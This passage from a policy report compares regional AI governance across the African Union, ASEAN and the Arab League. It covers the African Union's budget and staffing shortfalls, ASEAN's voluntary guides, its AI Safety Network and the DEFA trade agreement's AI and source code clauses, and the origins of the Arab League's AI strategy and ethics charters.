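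The overlap has much to do with how the Union divides its work. Its infrastructure and energy department led the work on the strategy, while the advisory group on AI deals with governance, peace and security. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is separate from the Union's secretariat, adopted its own resolution on AI in 2021 and promised a study on standards. Dersso and Habu warn of this fragmentation and recommend one framework for the whole Union, based on its existing law on human rights, data protection and cybersecurity. Without a single framework, a developer would have trouble knowing which body to deal with.

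Turobov published his study as a blog post, which does not explain how he selected or classified the 99 documents. He quotes many of them but does not count how many are binding or how many repeat one another. His study stops in 2024, before the strategy's first phase began. Because he studied what the Union wrote, he could not measure what governments did afterwards.

He still thinks the documents serve a purpose. In his view, the Union writes ambitious policy before it has the means to carry it out in order to attract money and political support. About 590 million Africans had no electricity in 2024, and a government that waited for full infrastructure before discussing AI might wait for decades. He also notes the risk that the plans will stop reflecting what the Union's institutions can do. That risk is higher for safety testing than for most AI policy, because a plan to train more programmers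 can succeed in part, while a testing body that exists only on paper does not make a dangerous model any safer.

In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (2026), legal commentator Chiara Spiniello argues that a continental strategy can also help African governments agree on priorities before an international negotiation reaches its final stage. Countries with little AI industry usually have little say in such talks, and 55 of them with a common position would be harder to ignore. But in April 2026, less than three months before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Commission had still not finished the common position.

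### Money and staff

Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the Commission, said in mid-2026 that the Union had only 30% of the staff and about 25% of the budget it needed. Channel Africa's *AU operating with only 30% of its required staffing levels* also reports that he promised an austerity budget for 2027, the year the Union is supposed to review its AI strategy.

Foreign donors provide nearly 70% of the African Union's $650 million budget, according to Eastleigh Voice's *African Union pushes for funding reforms as donor dependence persists*. The budget covers everything the Union does, from peace missions to public health, and about $195 million of it comes from other sources. In 2016 the Union's leaders agreed to fund more of the budget through a 0.2% levy on imports, but only 17 members have introduced it. Some members also pay their regular dues late, and the African Union's *Decisions*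 (2025) express concern at the "substantial amount outstanding" at the end of the financial year.

The strategy includes no cost estimate or staffing target for AI work. Its acknowledgements give some idea of current staffing, listing the head of the Information Society Division, who helped to lead the drafting, and a senior digital policy officer, who coordinated the Union's technical team. The EU's AI Office, by comparison, has more than 140 staff. Hiring is unlikely to close the gap soon, because in February 2026 the Executive Council made recruitment strictly dependent on available money.

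At the same session, ministers also criticised Union bodies for spending too little of the money they had, and ordered those that had spent less than 50% to submit plans for correcting this. The figures came from a mid-year report, so a rate just under half was not necessarily a failure, but ministers still demanded explanations.

Dependence on donors could also affect what the Union tests for. SABC News' *AU calls for united response to crises* reports that Edouard Bizimana, the Burundian foreign minister who chaired the Executive Council in 2026, argued that Africa must fund the Union itself to keep its decisions independent. The Embassy of Tanzania in Ethiopia's *Tanzania participates in the 49th ordinary session* reports that Tanzania made a related appeal when it supported the 2027 budget. The Executive Council has asked Union bodies for stronger agreements with donors, partly because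 donors had changed their priorities while approved programmes were under way. A testing laboratory could not work well on those terms, because it would need to keep its specialists for years and be free to examine models from the donors' own countries.

Outside money can still pay for serious work. Amani Africa's *African Union's financing envoy calls for financing sovereignty* cites a 2025 budget of $52.9 million for peace operations that came entirely from international partners. In July 2025 the Executive Council approved an extra $26.7 million for the mpox response, with $21.7 million coming from partners and the rest from Angola. That money went to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which already had medical expertise. The Union has no comparable agency for AI, so a donor who wanted to pay for model testing in Africa would first have to help create one.

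### The regional communities

Africa also has smaller regional organisations, known as regional economic communities, including the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the Southern African Development Community (SADC) and the East African Community. Officials from all three contributed to the continental strategy. According to the African Union, these communities' digital strategies concentrate on the foundations for AI, such as infrastructure, skills and regulation.

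The strategy gives these communities a supporting role. They are to help governments find gaps in their laws, take part in regional forums and encourage public and private investment. The strategy does not make any of them responsible for testing or approving AI systems. According to the strategy, their staff, like the Union's, still need training and tools.

Two of Africa's regional economic communities have stronger legal powers than the African Union. Since a reform in 2006, ECOWAS has been able to adopt regulations that apply directly in its member states, much as EU regulations do. The East African Community has a legislative assembly whose acts, once the heads of state approve them, take precedence over national law on matters its treaty covers. SADC relies mainly on protocols that its members must ratify.

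An ECOWAS regulation could therefore give AI developers duties in several countries at once, which the African Union cannot do. But it would cover a much smaller market than the African Union's, especially since Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. National authorities would still have to enforce it, and West African governments would need to find people who could judge the test results.

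## ASEAN's voluntary AI guides and its AI Safety Network

Like the African Union, ASEAN has no AI law. It began with advice for companies, whereas the African Union began with a development plan for governments. ASEAN adopted a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. A second guide, on generative AI, and a roadmap to 2030 followed in 2025, and that October the heads of government adopted a declaration founding an AI safety network. All four documents are soft law.

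### The 2024 Guide and how a company would use it

In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao (2025), called the Guide a "baseline standard" that balances the economic advantages of AI against its risks. The Guide is for organisations that design, develop or use AI commercially, and excludes military uses. It sets out seven principles, including fairness, safety and accountability, and explains how companies can apply them.

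A shorter part recommends steps for governments. One was to create a regional working group on AI governance, which ASEAN did, as Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* reports. The group coordinates members' AI policies and has become the main forum for the subject.

The Guide gives companies three options for human oversight. With a "human in the loop", the AI system only makes recommendations and a person makes each decision. With a "human over the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can take over if something unexpected happens. With a "human out of the loop", nobody supervises individual decisions. Companies choose by estimating how likely the system is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. Much of this comes from a framework Singapore had already written for its own companies.

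A bank in Manila, for example, might want software to screen loan applications. A wrong refusal could deprive someone of a home or a business, and a biased model could repeat the mistake thousands of times, so a loan officer should make each decision after seeing the model's recommendation and the main reasons for it. Before launch, the bank would test the software on past applications, compare its error rates for different groups of people and record the results. It would repeat the checks later, because a model trained on last year's borrowers may be less accurate for this year's. The bank could let software pick the adverts for its website without human review, since a badly chosen advert does little harm.

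The bank could also ignore all of this. Under the Guide, it reports to nobody, and no authority checks which option it chose. Philippine banking and privacy laws, which predate the Guide, would still apply.

The method is less useful for frontier models because it rates a system by its use, and a general-purpose model has more uses than its developer can list. A loan officer who reviews every decision an AI system makes also learns nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone write malicious software.

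### The generative AI guide and the roadmap

ASEAN's digital ministers approved the Expanded Guide, on generative AI, in January 2025. It covers dangers that the first Guide barely addressed, such as deepfakes, confident but false answers and leaks of confidential information. Its policy recommendations include testing, incident reporting and research on alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. An AI safety rule would cover these subjects, so governments could use the text as a starting point for one. But the Expanded Guide does not require developers to run tests or show the results to an authority.

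The Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030) is for governments, which face no penalty for falling behind it. Kao describes the Roadmap and the Expanded Guide as "practical tools" for carrying out responsible AI practices. Kao says the Roadmap was approved at the same ministerial meeting in January 2025, while Modern Diplomacy dates its approval to March.

The heads of government endorsed this approach at their summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. In their statement afterwards, they called the two guides a "foundational framework for guiding responsible AI adoption" (ASEAN, 2025). As the word "adoption" suggests, ASEAN mostly takes for granted in its documents that the region should use more AI, and focuses on how to do so responsibly. It gives much less attention to whether anyone should hold back a particular model.

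The same statement welcomes the signing of an agreement on competition law, ASEAN's first legally binding instrument on that subject. The members can therefore agree on binding rules when they want to. They chose a voluntary approach to AI, even if ASEAN's habit of consensus made that the easier choice.

### What the AI Safety Network is for

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, proposed the AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI Safe. ASEAN's digital ministers backed it that January. A Malaysian government centre then studied its feasibility and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration on 26 October. In its opening lines, they reaffirm a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

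The Network is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, written for civil society groups, lists the Network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and helping members develop safeguards. The dangers mentioned in the declaration include misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms. The declaration also names civil society groups as partners, alongside universities and companies, which gives civil society groups a basis for asking to take part.

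The Network's job is narrower than its name suggests. CADE's list does not include testing models, approving them or demanding information from developers. The Network could still improve testing indirectly, for example by training officials to read a developer's safety report or by circulating a warning that one member had received about a model.

The Network will also have little independence. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the digital ministers put the working group on AI governance in the lead and described the Network as one of the "supporting mechanisms". The Network exists to support that working group and the regular meeting of senior digital officials. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) adds that a Governing Council of senior officials would set the Network's direction and a dedicated secretariat would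 run its operations. If the secretariat's experts concluded that a model was dangerous, they would advise officials, who would have to persuade their own governments to act.

The ministers' broad plans for AI cooperation include sharing advice on AI infrastructure, exploring practical uses and setting up "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox can reveal failures before a product reaches the public, but companies usually enter one because they want to launch something, so a developer with a worrying test result would have little reason to join.

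In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* in July 2026, Kao (2026) called the Network the first regionally endorsed AI safety network in the world and said there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". None of the Network's known functions would let it stop a developer from building AI that does either.

The Network's founders also had a diplomatic aim. Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that the head of MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian agency that led the preparations, said the Network should give the region a "better voice on the global stage". It could do this without any testing capacity, as long as members agree on a position before global talks begin.

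### Whether the Network has opened

Malaysia was to present a formal proposal on how to organise the Network to the digital ministers in January 2026, and the US-ASEAN Business Council expected the headquarters to open early that year. The ministers met in Hanoi and endorsed the founding declaration. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, then announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). It will be separate from ASEAN's main secretariat in Jakarta. His statement gave no opening date, staff number or budget.

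Six months later Kao said that ASEAN would formally establish the Network "within this year". By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign that it had done so, and no figures for the Network's staff or budget were public.

The leaders met again in Manila in November. *Singapore to prioritise deeper integration and wider partnerships as ASEAN chair* (Tham, 2026) lists the meeting's main achievements as the signing of a binding agreement on the digital economy and progress on trade pacts, and does not mention the Network. A news story would probably leave out a small administrative step, so the omission is weak evidence that nothing happened, but it suggests that the Network was not one of the summit's main results.

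Malaysia was the main country to raise AI governance in Manila. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is developed and governed (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026). Malaysia also asked for closer cooperation with China on AI safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). Malaysia, which hosts the Network, therefore still wants stronger rules, but Anwar's position would carry more weight if the Network had a working secretariat.

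Delays like this are common in ASEAN. In October 2024, it launched a regional computer emergency response team, which shares warnings about cyberattacks. In May 2026, its leaders were still welcoming "progress in operationalising" the team in their statement after a summit in Cebu (ASEAN, 2026). The team had a clearer task than the Network has, and it could connect national teams that members already had. Most members have no equivalent body for testing AI.

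Money may explain part of the delay. According to CADE, the declaration left ministers to find a "sustainable funding model". Malaysia, as host, will presumably pay some of the costs. All members contribute equally to ASEAN's main secretariat, so its budget can grow only as fast as the most reluctant member will accept. If the Network used the same formula, Laos would owe as much as Singapore. Voluntary contributions could raise more, as could foreign partners such as Japan. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japan already has a joint AI initiative with ASEAN.

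A small secretariat could organise meetings and training, but examining frontier models would cost far more. Until ASEAN publishes a budget, outsiders cannot tell which of these jobs the Network is supposed to do.

### The gap between members

Vietnam has gone further than any other ASEAN member in regulating AI by law. Its National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first general AI law in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, before anyone puts it into use. ASEAN itself has never adopted a binding deployment requirement of this kind for companies.

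A developer that refused to comply with Vietnam's law would risk losing a market of about 100 million people. If the same rule applied across ASEAN, the developer could lose a market of about 700 million. Many of them have low incomes, which makes the difference in revenue harder to predict.

Singapore has more technical expertise but no general AI law. It has had an AI safety institute since 2024, and it offers companies AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit for checking their systems against a set of principles. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) describes the institute as business-friendly and focused on innovation and practical use. Singapore also passes binding rules on narrow problems, such as its 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections.

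Several members are in between. Malaysia has a national AI office that coordinates policy, and Indonesia has a national strategy and has announced plans for a regulation, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Members of Congress in the Philippines have drafted AI legislation, and in January 2024 the speaker of the House of Representatives said the country would in 2026 present ASEAN with a regulatory framework based on it.

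Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are still in the early stages of developing and using AI. Modern Diplomacy also counts Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN in October 2025, among the members least prepared for it. ISIS Malaysia points out that a government with little experience of AI may not recognise the harm AI causes, and that many members lack the expertise to audit a company's private algorithms. For example, if a chatbot gave bad medical advice in Lao, the government of Laos might learn of it only after people had been hurt.

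A shared testing body would most help members with few experts, but because they would contribute the least at first, it depends on Singapore and a few others being willing to help. ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, argues for building the Network in phases: agreeing on its scope and definitions, then running training and pilot projects, and finally creating a permanent group that includes people from outside government. It also warns that Malaysia's AI office must develop its expertise before it can credibly lead the others.

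### The case for voluntary rules

The Lowy Institute thinks the voluntary approach suits a group whose members have little in common politically or economically. All of them can take part, and the poorer ones get time to catch up before they have to enforce anything. A binding duty to test models would achieve little in a country with no regulator able to interpret the results. It might even do harm if officials approved a dangerous product because the paperwork was complete.

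Soft law has also let ASEAN move quickly. ASEAN expanded its first Guide to cover generative AI after eleven months, much less time than the EU's AI Act took.

Speed is useful only if companies and governments follow the advice, and ASEAN has no regional system for checking whether they do. The Lowy Institute therefore recommends starting with a regional review of how members carry out the principles, national AI offices, and funding for states that are behind. It warns that without these steps, ASEAN's approach could "slip into insignificance". Members' rules might also diverge as each country copies from the EU, the United States or China, leaving companies to deal with several sets of rules in a region that is trying to become a single market.

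A review would be a modest step for ASEAN, since it need not involve penalties. Members could report each year whether they had a body responsible for AI safety, whether developers had to tell it about serious incidents, and how many developers had reported one. Poor results might embarrass a government into acting. But ASEAN governments generally avoid criticising one another in public, and a review in which every state assessed itself would reveal little.

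### The case for binding rules

The argument for a treaty is mainly about harms that cross borders. In Modern Diplomacy, the political commentator Kyle Dane Ballogan argues that ASEAN will struggle to align members' responses to disinformation, cyberattacks and similar dangers without binding rules, and that a common law would give members collective leverage against misuse. Ballogan wants ASEAN to learn from the EU's AI Act, especially its risk tiers, technical assistance and phased deadlines. He suggests that Singapore could finish the work in 2027 if the Philippines did not.

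Ballogan attributes the uneven use of the guides to shortages of money, institutions and skills. A treaty would not supply any of these by itself, so the phased deadlines and technical assistance are the most useful part of the proposal. For instance, Singapore and Vietnam could take on a duty immediately, while Laos and Timor-Leste could join several years later, after receiving training that would still need funding.

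His precedent is the 2002 ASEAN agreement on haze, the smoke that drifts across borders when people burn forests and peatland. It shows that members can make a treaty about a shared danger. But Indonesia, where most of the smoke came from, did not ratify the agreement until 2014, so the treaty did not bind Indonesia for more than a decade. Even after that, ASEAN had no court or fines to enforce it, and severe haze returned in 2015.

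An AI treaty would face a different version of this problem. Most frontier developers are outside the region, and even a fully ratified treaty would reach them only through national laws. But no ASEAN member has a large frontier developer to protect, which could make agreement easier than it was on haze. Members that hope to attract data centres and other AI investment may be more cautious.

ASEAN members could agree to tell one another about serious AI incidents, which would commit them to more than general advice but less than a full treaty. This would demand less expertise than a duty to test models, and the Network's secretariat could handle the messages. If incidents kept involving the same model, members would have a concrete reason to restrict it. The agreement would work only if governments heard about incidents, so they would also need national rules requiring companies to report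 them.

### What the 2026 and 2027 chairs want

The country that chairs ASEAN each year strongly influences its agenda. Malaysia used its turn to promote the Safety Network. The Philippines, which took over for 2026, concentrated on helping small businesses and health services use AI. Its main proposal was a leaders' declaration on AI-powered growth for small firms, due for adoption in Manila in November. At the Cebu summit it also proposed a hub to give small firms AI tools, training and shared computing power.

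These priorities have an economic rationale, since about 97% of businesses in the region are small or medium-sized, according to the Lowy Institute, and few can afford their own AI specialists. But the priorities did not amount to the regional legal framework that the speaker of the Philippine House had promised in 2024. They also show how a project without its own staff or budget can lose momentum when the chair changes.

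Singapore takes over as ASEAN chair for 2027 with the theme "Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships". Tham reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, in his speech at the Manila summit, presented AI as an opportunity and called for closer links in digital technology. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, had given more detail in June. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Hariz Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore will build on the Philippines' work with small firms and invest in language models, training programmes and governance toolkits that the whole region can use. Singapore also wants to align members' approaches to governing AI.

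The toolkits are the part most relevant to safety. If they included tests in Southeast Asian languages, a regulator in Cambodia could check a chatbot without designing its own. Singapore has relevant experience because it developed SEA-LION, an open model trained on the region's languages, which users had downloaded more than 200,000 times by June 2026. Teo has not said that companies would have to use the toolkits. She also argued that countries need not own every part of the AI industry, from chips to data, as long as they can govern the technology effectively and choose their own partners.

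Singapore has been more ambitious about safety outside ASEAN. At the United Nations in September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards and raised the possibility of a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). The same month, another minister, Tan Kiat How, said countries with different regulations could still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). In October, Balakrishnan warned of the risks from increasingly autonomous AI agents in a speech that also covered Singapore's plans as ASEAN chair (CNA, *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair*, 2026).

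Singapore could bring those proposals to ASEAN in 2027, starting with common tests or an agreement on reporting incidents. It would need the consent of the other ten members and Malaysia's help with the Network, and it would have only a year as chair. Timor-Leste, one of the members least prepared for AI, is due to chair ASEAN in 2029.

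## ASEAN's binding digital economy agreement and what it says on AI

ASEAN's guides and its AI Safety Network are voluntary, but the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which member states' ministers signed in Manila on 14 November 2026, is binding and covers AI. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and lists common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI.

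DEFA is mainly a trade agreement. A company working in several ASEAN countries has to follow different national rules on customer data, electronic documents and online payments (Yeo, 2026, *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?*). The negotiators wanted to bring those rules closer together.

ASEAN does not appear to have published the signed text by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore have to infer what its AI and source code articles require from official summaries, the negotiating mandate and analyses mostly written before the signing.

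### Three years of negotiation

ASEAN has been making digital agreements since 2000. Tan, Chan and Foo describe many of the later ones as soft law in *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*. A binding agreement on electronic commerce followed in 2019, and DEFA will replace it.

The leaders started the process in Jakarta on 5 September 2023 with a statement, ASEAN (2023), and attached a framework for the talks. Boston Consulting Group produced the study behind the plan with support from the Australian government, and ASEAN later published a summary (ASEAN, 2024). Some of the poorer members were sceptical at first. An ASEAN official quoted in GovInsider's *ASEAN's digital economy framework to cement regional integration* recalled that they expected the agreement mainly to benefit Singapore and Malaysia.

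Thailand led the negotiations. ASEAN (2025) announced their "substantial conclusion" in October 2025, after fourteen rounds. But according to The Manila Times' *Asean digital economy agreement nears completion* (2026), the committee was still settling parts of the text at its eighteenth meeting in March 2026. GovInsider's *ASEAN member states come to agreement on DEFA* reports that officials then missed an April target because members still disagreed. In May the economic ministers told their senior officials to resolve the remaining issues, and the officials finished in Manila on 29 May.

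The whole process took a little over three years, about as long as the EU needed to pass the AI Act. ASEAN's speed in writing AI guides is therefore weak evidence of how fast it could agree on a binding AI rule.

### When DEFA takes effect and whom it binds

Singapore's trade ministry says DEFA will enter into force 180 days after the signing, which means 13 May 2027. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives the same period. But some members also need domestic approval. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March 2026 that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement, and it is unclear what happens if a member has not done so by May. Members signed ASEAN's e-commerce agreement in January 2019, and it took effect only in December 2021.

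"Legally binding" here means governments owe duties to one another. Like other ASEAN agreements, DEFA applies to companies only through national law, so it could not by itself require a developer to test a model.

If a government breaks the agreement, the others may have a remedy. Under Article 24 of the ASEAN Charter, disputes over economic agreements go to ASEAN's trade dispute procedure unless the agreement provides otherwise. The governments first hold consultations. If these fail, a panel can rule on the case, and a state that ignores the ruling can lose trade benefits. Only governments can bring a case, and ASEAN's members have been very reluctant to do so.

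DEFA's drafters may have excluded some or all of its articles from this procedure. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement between ASEAN countries and five of their neighbours, set a precedent by excluding its entire chapter on electronic commerce from dispute settlement. ASEAN's summary of DEFA from May 2026 does not mention disputes.

The wording of each article matters as much as the procedure. DEFA bans import duties on digital transmissions, according to techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*. A government that charged a tariff on downloaded software would clearly break that ban. It is much harder to show that a government has broken an article that only commits it to cooperate.

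### The AI article is probably a promise to cooperate

The negotiating mandate, ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), placed AI under the heading "Cooperation on Emerging Topics". The aim was to set up "mechanisms for regulatory cooperation" so that standards and regulations could keep up with the technology. Before the text was final, JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, found that the provisions on emerging technologies covered cooperation and sharing best practice but "lack binding obligations". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* also describes the AI part as cooperation.

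Some official descriptions seem stronger. Singapore's trade ministry said that DEFA "breaks new ground" by addressing AI, financial technology and source code protection (Abu Hassan, 2026). But an article can be new to ASEAN and still be only a promise to cooperate. ASEAN's own summary mentions AI once, as an example of an emerging technology (ASEAN, 2026). Nuval (2026) reports from the signing that members plan to use AI to promote innovation.

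The negotiators could have strengthened the article after JETRO wrote about it. But neither Cepeda nor Nuval, who both reported on the signing, mentions a duty to test AI systems, though it would have been one of the most striking provisions in the agreement.

DEFA's AI article might resemble the one in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. That article requires them to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. A government that held a few meetings but wrote no rules could still argue that it had tried. If DEFA's article is similar, applying dispute settlement to it would make little difference, because a member could win a case only if another had refused almost all cooperation.

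A duty to cooperate could still be useful. If Singapore's AI safety institute found a serious fault in a model, Cambodia could cite the treaty when it asked for the results. The AI Safety Network could pass them on, but the digital and economic ministers would have to work together, because the former oversee the Network and the latter negotiated DEFA.

### What a source code clause does

DEFA's protection for source code may affect AI safety more than its AI article. Source code is the instructions programmers write for a computer. Companies usually keep it secret because a competitor could copy its ideas, and copyright protects only how the programmer expressed them.

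Governments have sometimes demanded source code from foreign companies as a condition of market entry. Many trade agreements now forbid this. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a brief for the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), explains that the ban generally covers mass-market software but typically excludes software for critical infrastructure and software customised for a government.

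A complete ban would make some kinds of regulation very difficult. An authority may need the code to find out why a lending system rejects applicants from one ethnic group, or whether a medical device is safe. Mahusin and Prilliadi therefore distinguish access from disclosure. With access, officials examine the code under controlled conditions, for instance on the company's premises, and do not publish or share it.

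Several ASEAN members already have such powers. Indonesia requires suppliers of customised public-sector software to hand over the code or leave it with a third party. In Malaysia, police investigating a crime can compel access with a magistrate's warrant. Thai agencies can disclose trade secrets, including code, when public health or safety requires it.

Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA ban forced disclosure as a condition of market access but explicitly let regulators and courts examine code before and after a product goes on sale. They also warned against protecting algorithms so broadly that regulators could not check automated decisions. The signed text may or may not follow this advice.

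### An example: Vietnam orders a developer to hand over a model

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to offer a medical chatbot in Vietnam. Vietnam classifies the chatbot as high-risk and orders the company to hand over the trained model and source code for safety testing before release.

The clause probably doesn't cover the trained model, which consists mostly of parameters rather than instructions written by programmers. Some recent agreements also protect algorithms "expressed in that source code", but parameters are not expressed in the code either. Vietnam could therefore demand to test the running model, with its safeguards switched off if necessary, without asking for any code. The company might argue that the parameters deserve the same protection as code because a thief could use them to copy the entire product. That risk justifies testing on a secure computer that the company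 controls, but it doesn't justify refusing the test.

The order for the code is harder to justify, because Vietnam has made it a condition of entering the market. Whether DEFA would allow it depends on which earlier agreement the drafters followed. Mahusin and Prilliadi compare several of these agreements, including the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact between the United Kingdom and countries around the Pacific.

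| If DEFA's clause follows | Code before release | Code in an investigation after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| The CPTPP | Generally forbidden | Not clearly guaranteed |
| Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, the UK or South Korea | No clear exception | Allowed, with safeguards against leaks |
| The EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | Allowed, for example to check that a product meets legal standards | Allowed |

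Trade agreements usually also have general exceptions for matters such as health and public order. To use one, Vietnam would normally have to show that its demand was necessary. It might struggle to show that it needed the code, which by itself reveals little about the chatbot's medical advice.

Even if DEFA included a broad exception, Vietnam would still have duties under the CPTPP, to which Singapore also belongs. If the two agreements differed, Singapore could object under the stricter one.

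Protection can also depend on the developer's nationality. The CPTPP clause protects software whose owner comes from another member country. If DEFA has the same limit, it would protect the Singaporean company but not necessarily American or Chinese companies, which make up most frontier developers. An American company might instead be protected by a trade deal between the United States and the individual ASEAN member.

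Vietnam can therefore avoid most of these problems by asking for the model but not the code, at least until something goes wrong. Any other member that wanted to test frontier models could do the same if it had people who could run the tests.

### Whether trade agreements can carry safety rules

ASEAN's AI declarations are not legally binding but DEFA is, which makes the trade agreement an attractive place for safety rules. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* made a similar argument during the negotiations, when only six members had explicit AI strategies. It said that AI commitments in DEFA could align the region's approach with global standards and reduce the risks.

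A trade agreement also lets governments bargain across issues. A country with little interest in testing AI systems might accept a requirement to test them in return for easier access to its neighbours' markets, which a treaty on AI alone would not offer.

DEFA's flexibility would also help, because members that are ready can start an initiative, such as a common test, and let the others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said this would keep ASEAN from having to move at the pace of its slowest member.

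The objection is that trade agreements are meant to remove barriers, and a safety test is a barrier to companies that fail it. ASEAN's summary of DEFA lists "reducing barriers to cross-border digital trade" among its benefits. The OECD's *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration* estimates that DEFA could raise trade between members by 13% to 20%, depending on how ambitious it is. Trade rules of this kind mostly limit what governments may demand from companies, whereas a safety rule requires governments to demand something.

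Business groups also made detailed proposals for those limits. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European companies, wrote 94 pages of draft suggestions for the treaty. One was that members should not use data localisation, meaning rules that keep data inside a country, "as a cybersecurity tool". Data localisation can raise costs without making data safer, so there are good arguments against it. But a rule that developers must keep a copy of a model on local servers for inspectors could meet the same resistance.

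Easing trade and requiring AI safety checks conflict less when countries already have different rules. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026), a commentary for the Indonesian think tank CSIS, cites an industry estimate that incompatible digital regulations cost businesses in the region $15 billion to $20 billion a year. If several ASEAN countries each introduced their own AI tests, developers would repeat much of the same work. A common test, with each country accepting the others' results, would lower developers' costs and still keep untested models off the market. Trade negotiators have a reason to support such a rule, but it will become attractive to companies only after more governments follow Vietnam in making checks compulsory.

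A binding agreement also achieves little if governments do not implement it. Rafitrandi and Setiawan warn that DEFA's benefits depend on ratification and consistent enforcement, and that ASEAN governments often announce digital plans without carrying them out. Analysts in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) think the real measure of success will be whether members can respond to the risks of technologies such as AI.

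In *ASEANデジタル経済枠組み協定（DEFA）の意義*, a Japanese brief on the agreement's significance, Isono (2026) argues against judging DEFA only by its number of binding commitments. ASEAN often integrates through practical work, such as aligning national systems, training officials and running joint projects. For example, pairs of countries linked their payment systems so that travellers could pay by scanning a QR code, and in 2022 five members signed an agreement to expand these links. Rafitrandi and Setiawan credit the central banks' leadership for much of this progress.

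AI testing could develop in the same way, starting with two members accepting each other's results for one kind of system. But the central banks already had the staff, money and authority that AI testing still lacks in most member states. Testing is also not among the projects Gan suggested for DEFA's first months, which were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

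## The Arab League's AI strategy and ethics charter

The Arab League has 22 member states and no binding agreement on AI. Its AI strategy and ethics charter are soft law. ALECSO, the League's organisation for education, culture and science, has a separate charter. So does ICESCO, a similar body for the Islamic world that does not belong to the League. The three charters appeared within a year under similar names, and news reports have confused them.

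### The unified strategy

The League set up an Arab Working Group on AI in 2019 to write a common strategy and narrow the digital divide between richer and poorer countries, according to *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (Pericàs Riera, 2026), a policy brief for the College of Europe. In December 2021, the League's communications department finished a draft, *مقترح الرؤية الاستراتيجية العربية الموحدة للذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Proposal for a unified Arab strategic vision for AI"). *Proposal for a unified Arab strategic vision for artificial intelligence* (2021), a summary by the UN's commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), lists the fields in which members would cooperate, including Arabic language processing, health care, disaster management and cybersecurity.

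The League adopted the strategy in January 2025 at a council session hosted by Egypt, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt proposes Arab AI Council to unify policies*. This was probably the council of Arab communications ministers, because the outlet calls it the 28th session and that council held its 29th a year later. The League therefore took more than five years to agree on a strategy that creates no legal duties.

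The strategy has five pillars: a charter for responsible AI, support for innovation, a common framework for governing data, cooperation on cybersecurity, and better digital infrastructure in the countries that are behind. The OECD summary adds training, human rights and the "safe use of AI". Neither account mentions a duty to test models or report incidents. The League left most of the detail on ethics and safety to the charter, a later document.

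### Which body approved which charter

ALECSO started work on its charter in December 2024. When it convened its experts, it called the project the "Arab Charter for Artificial Intelligence Ethics", a name almost identical to that of the League's charter. ALECSO says it adopted the finished text, retitled the "ALECSO Charter on AI Ethics", at an online meeting on 17 June 2025.

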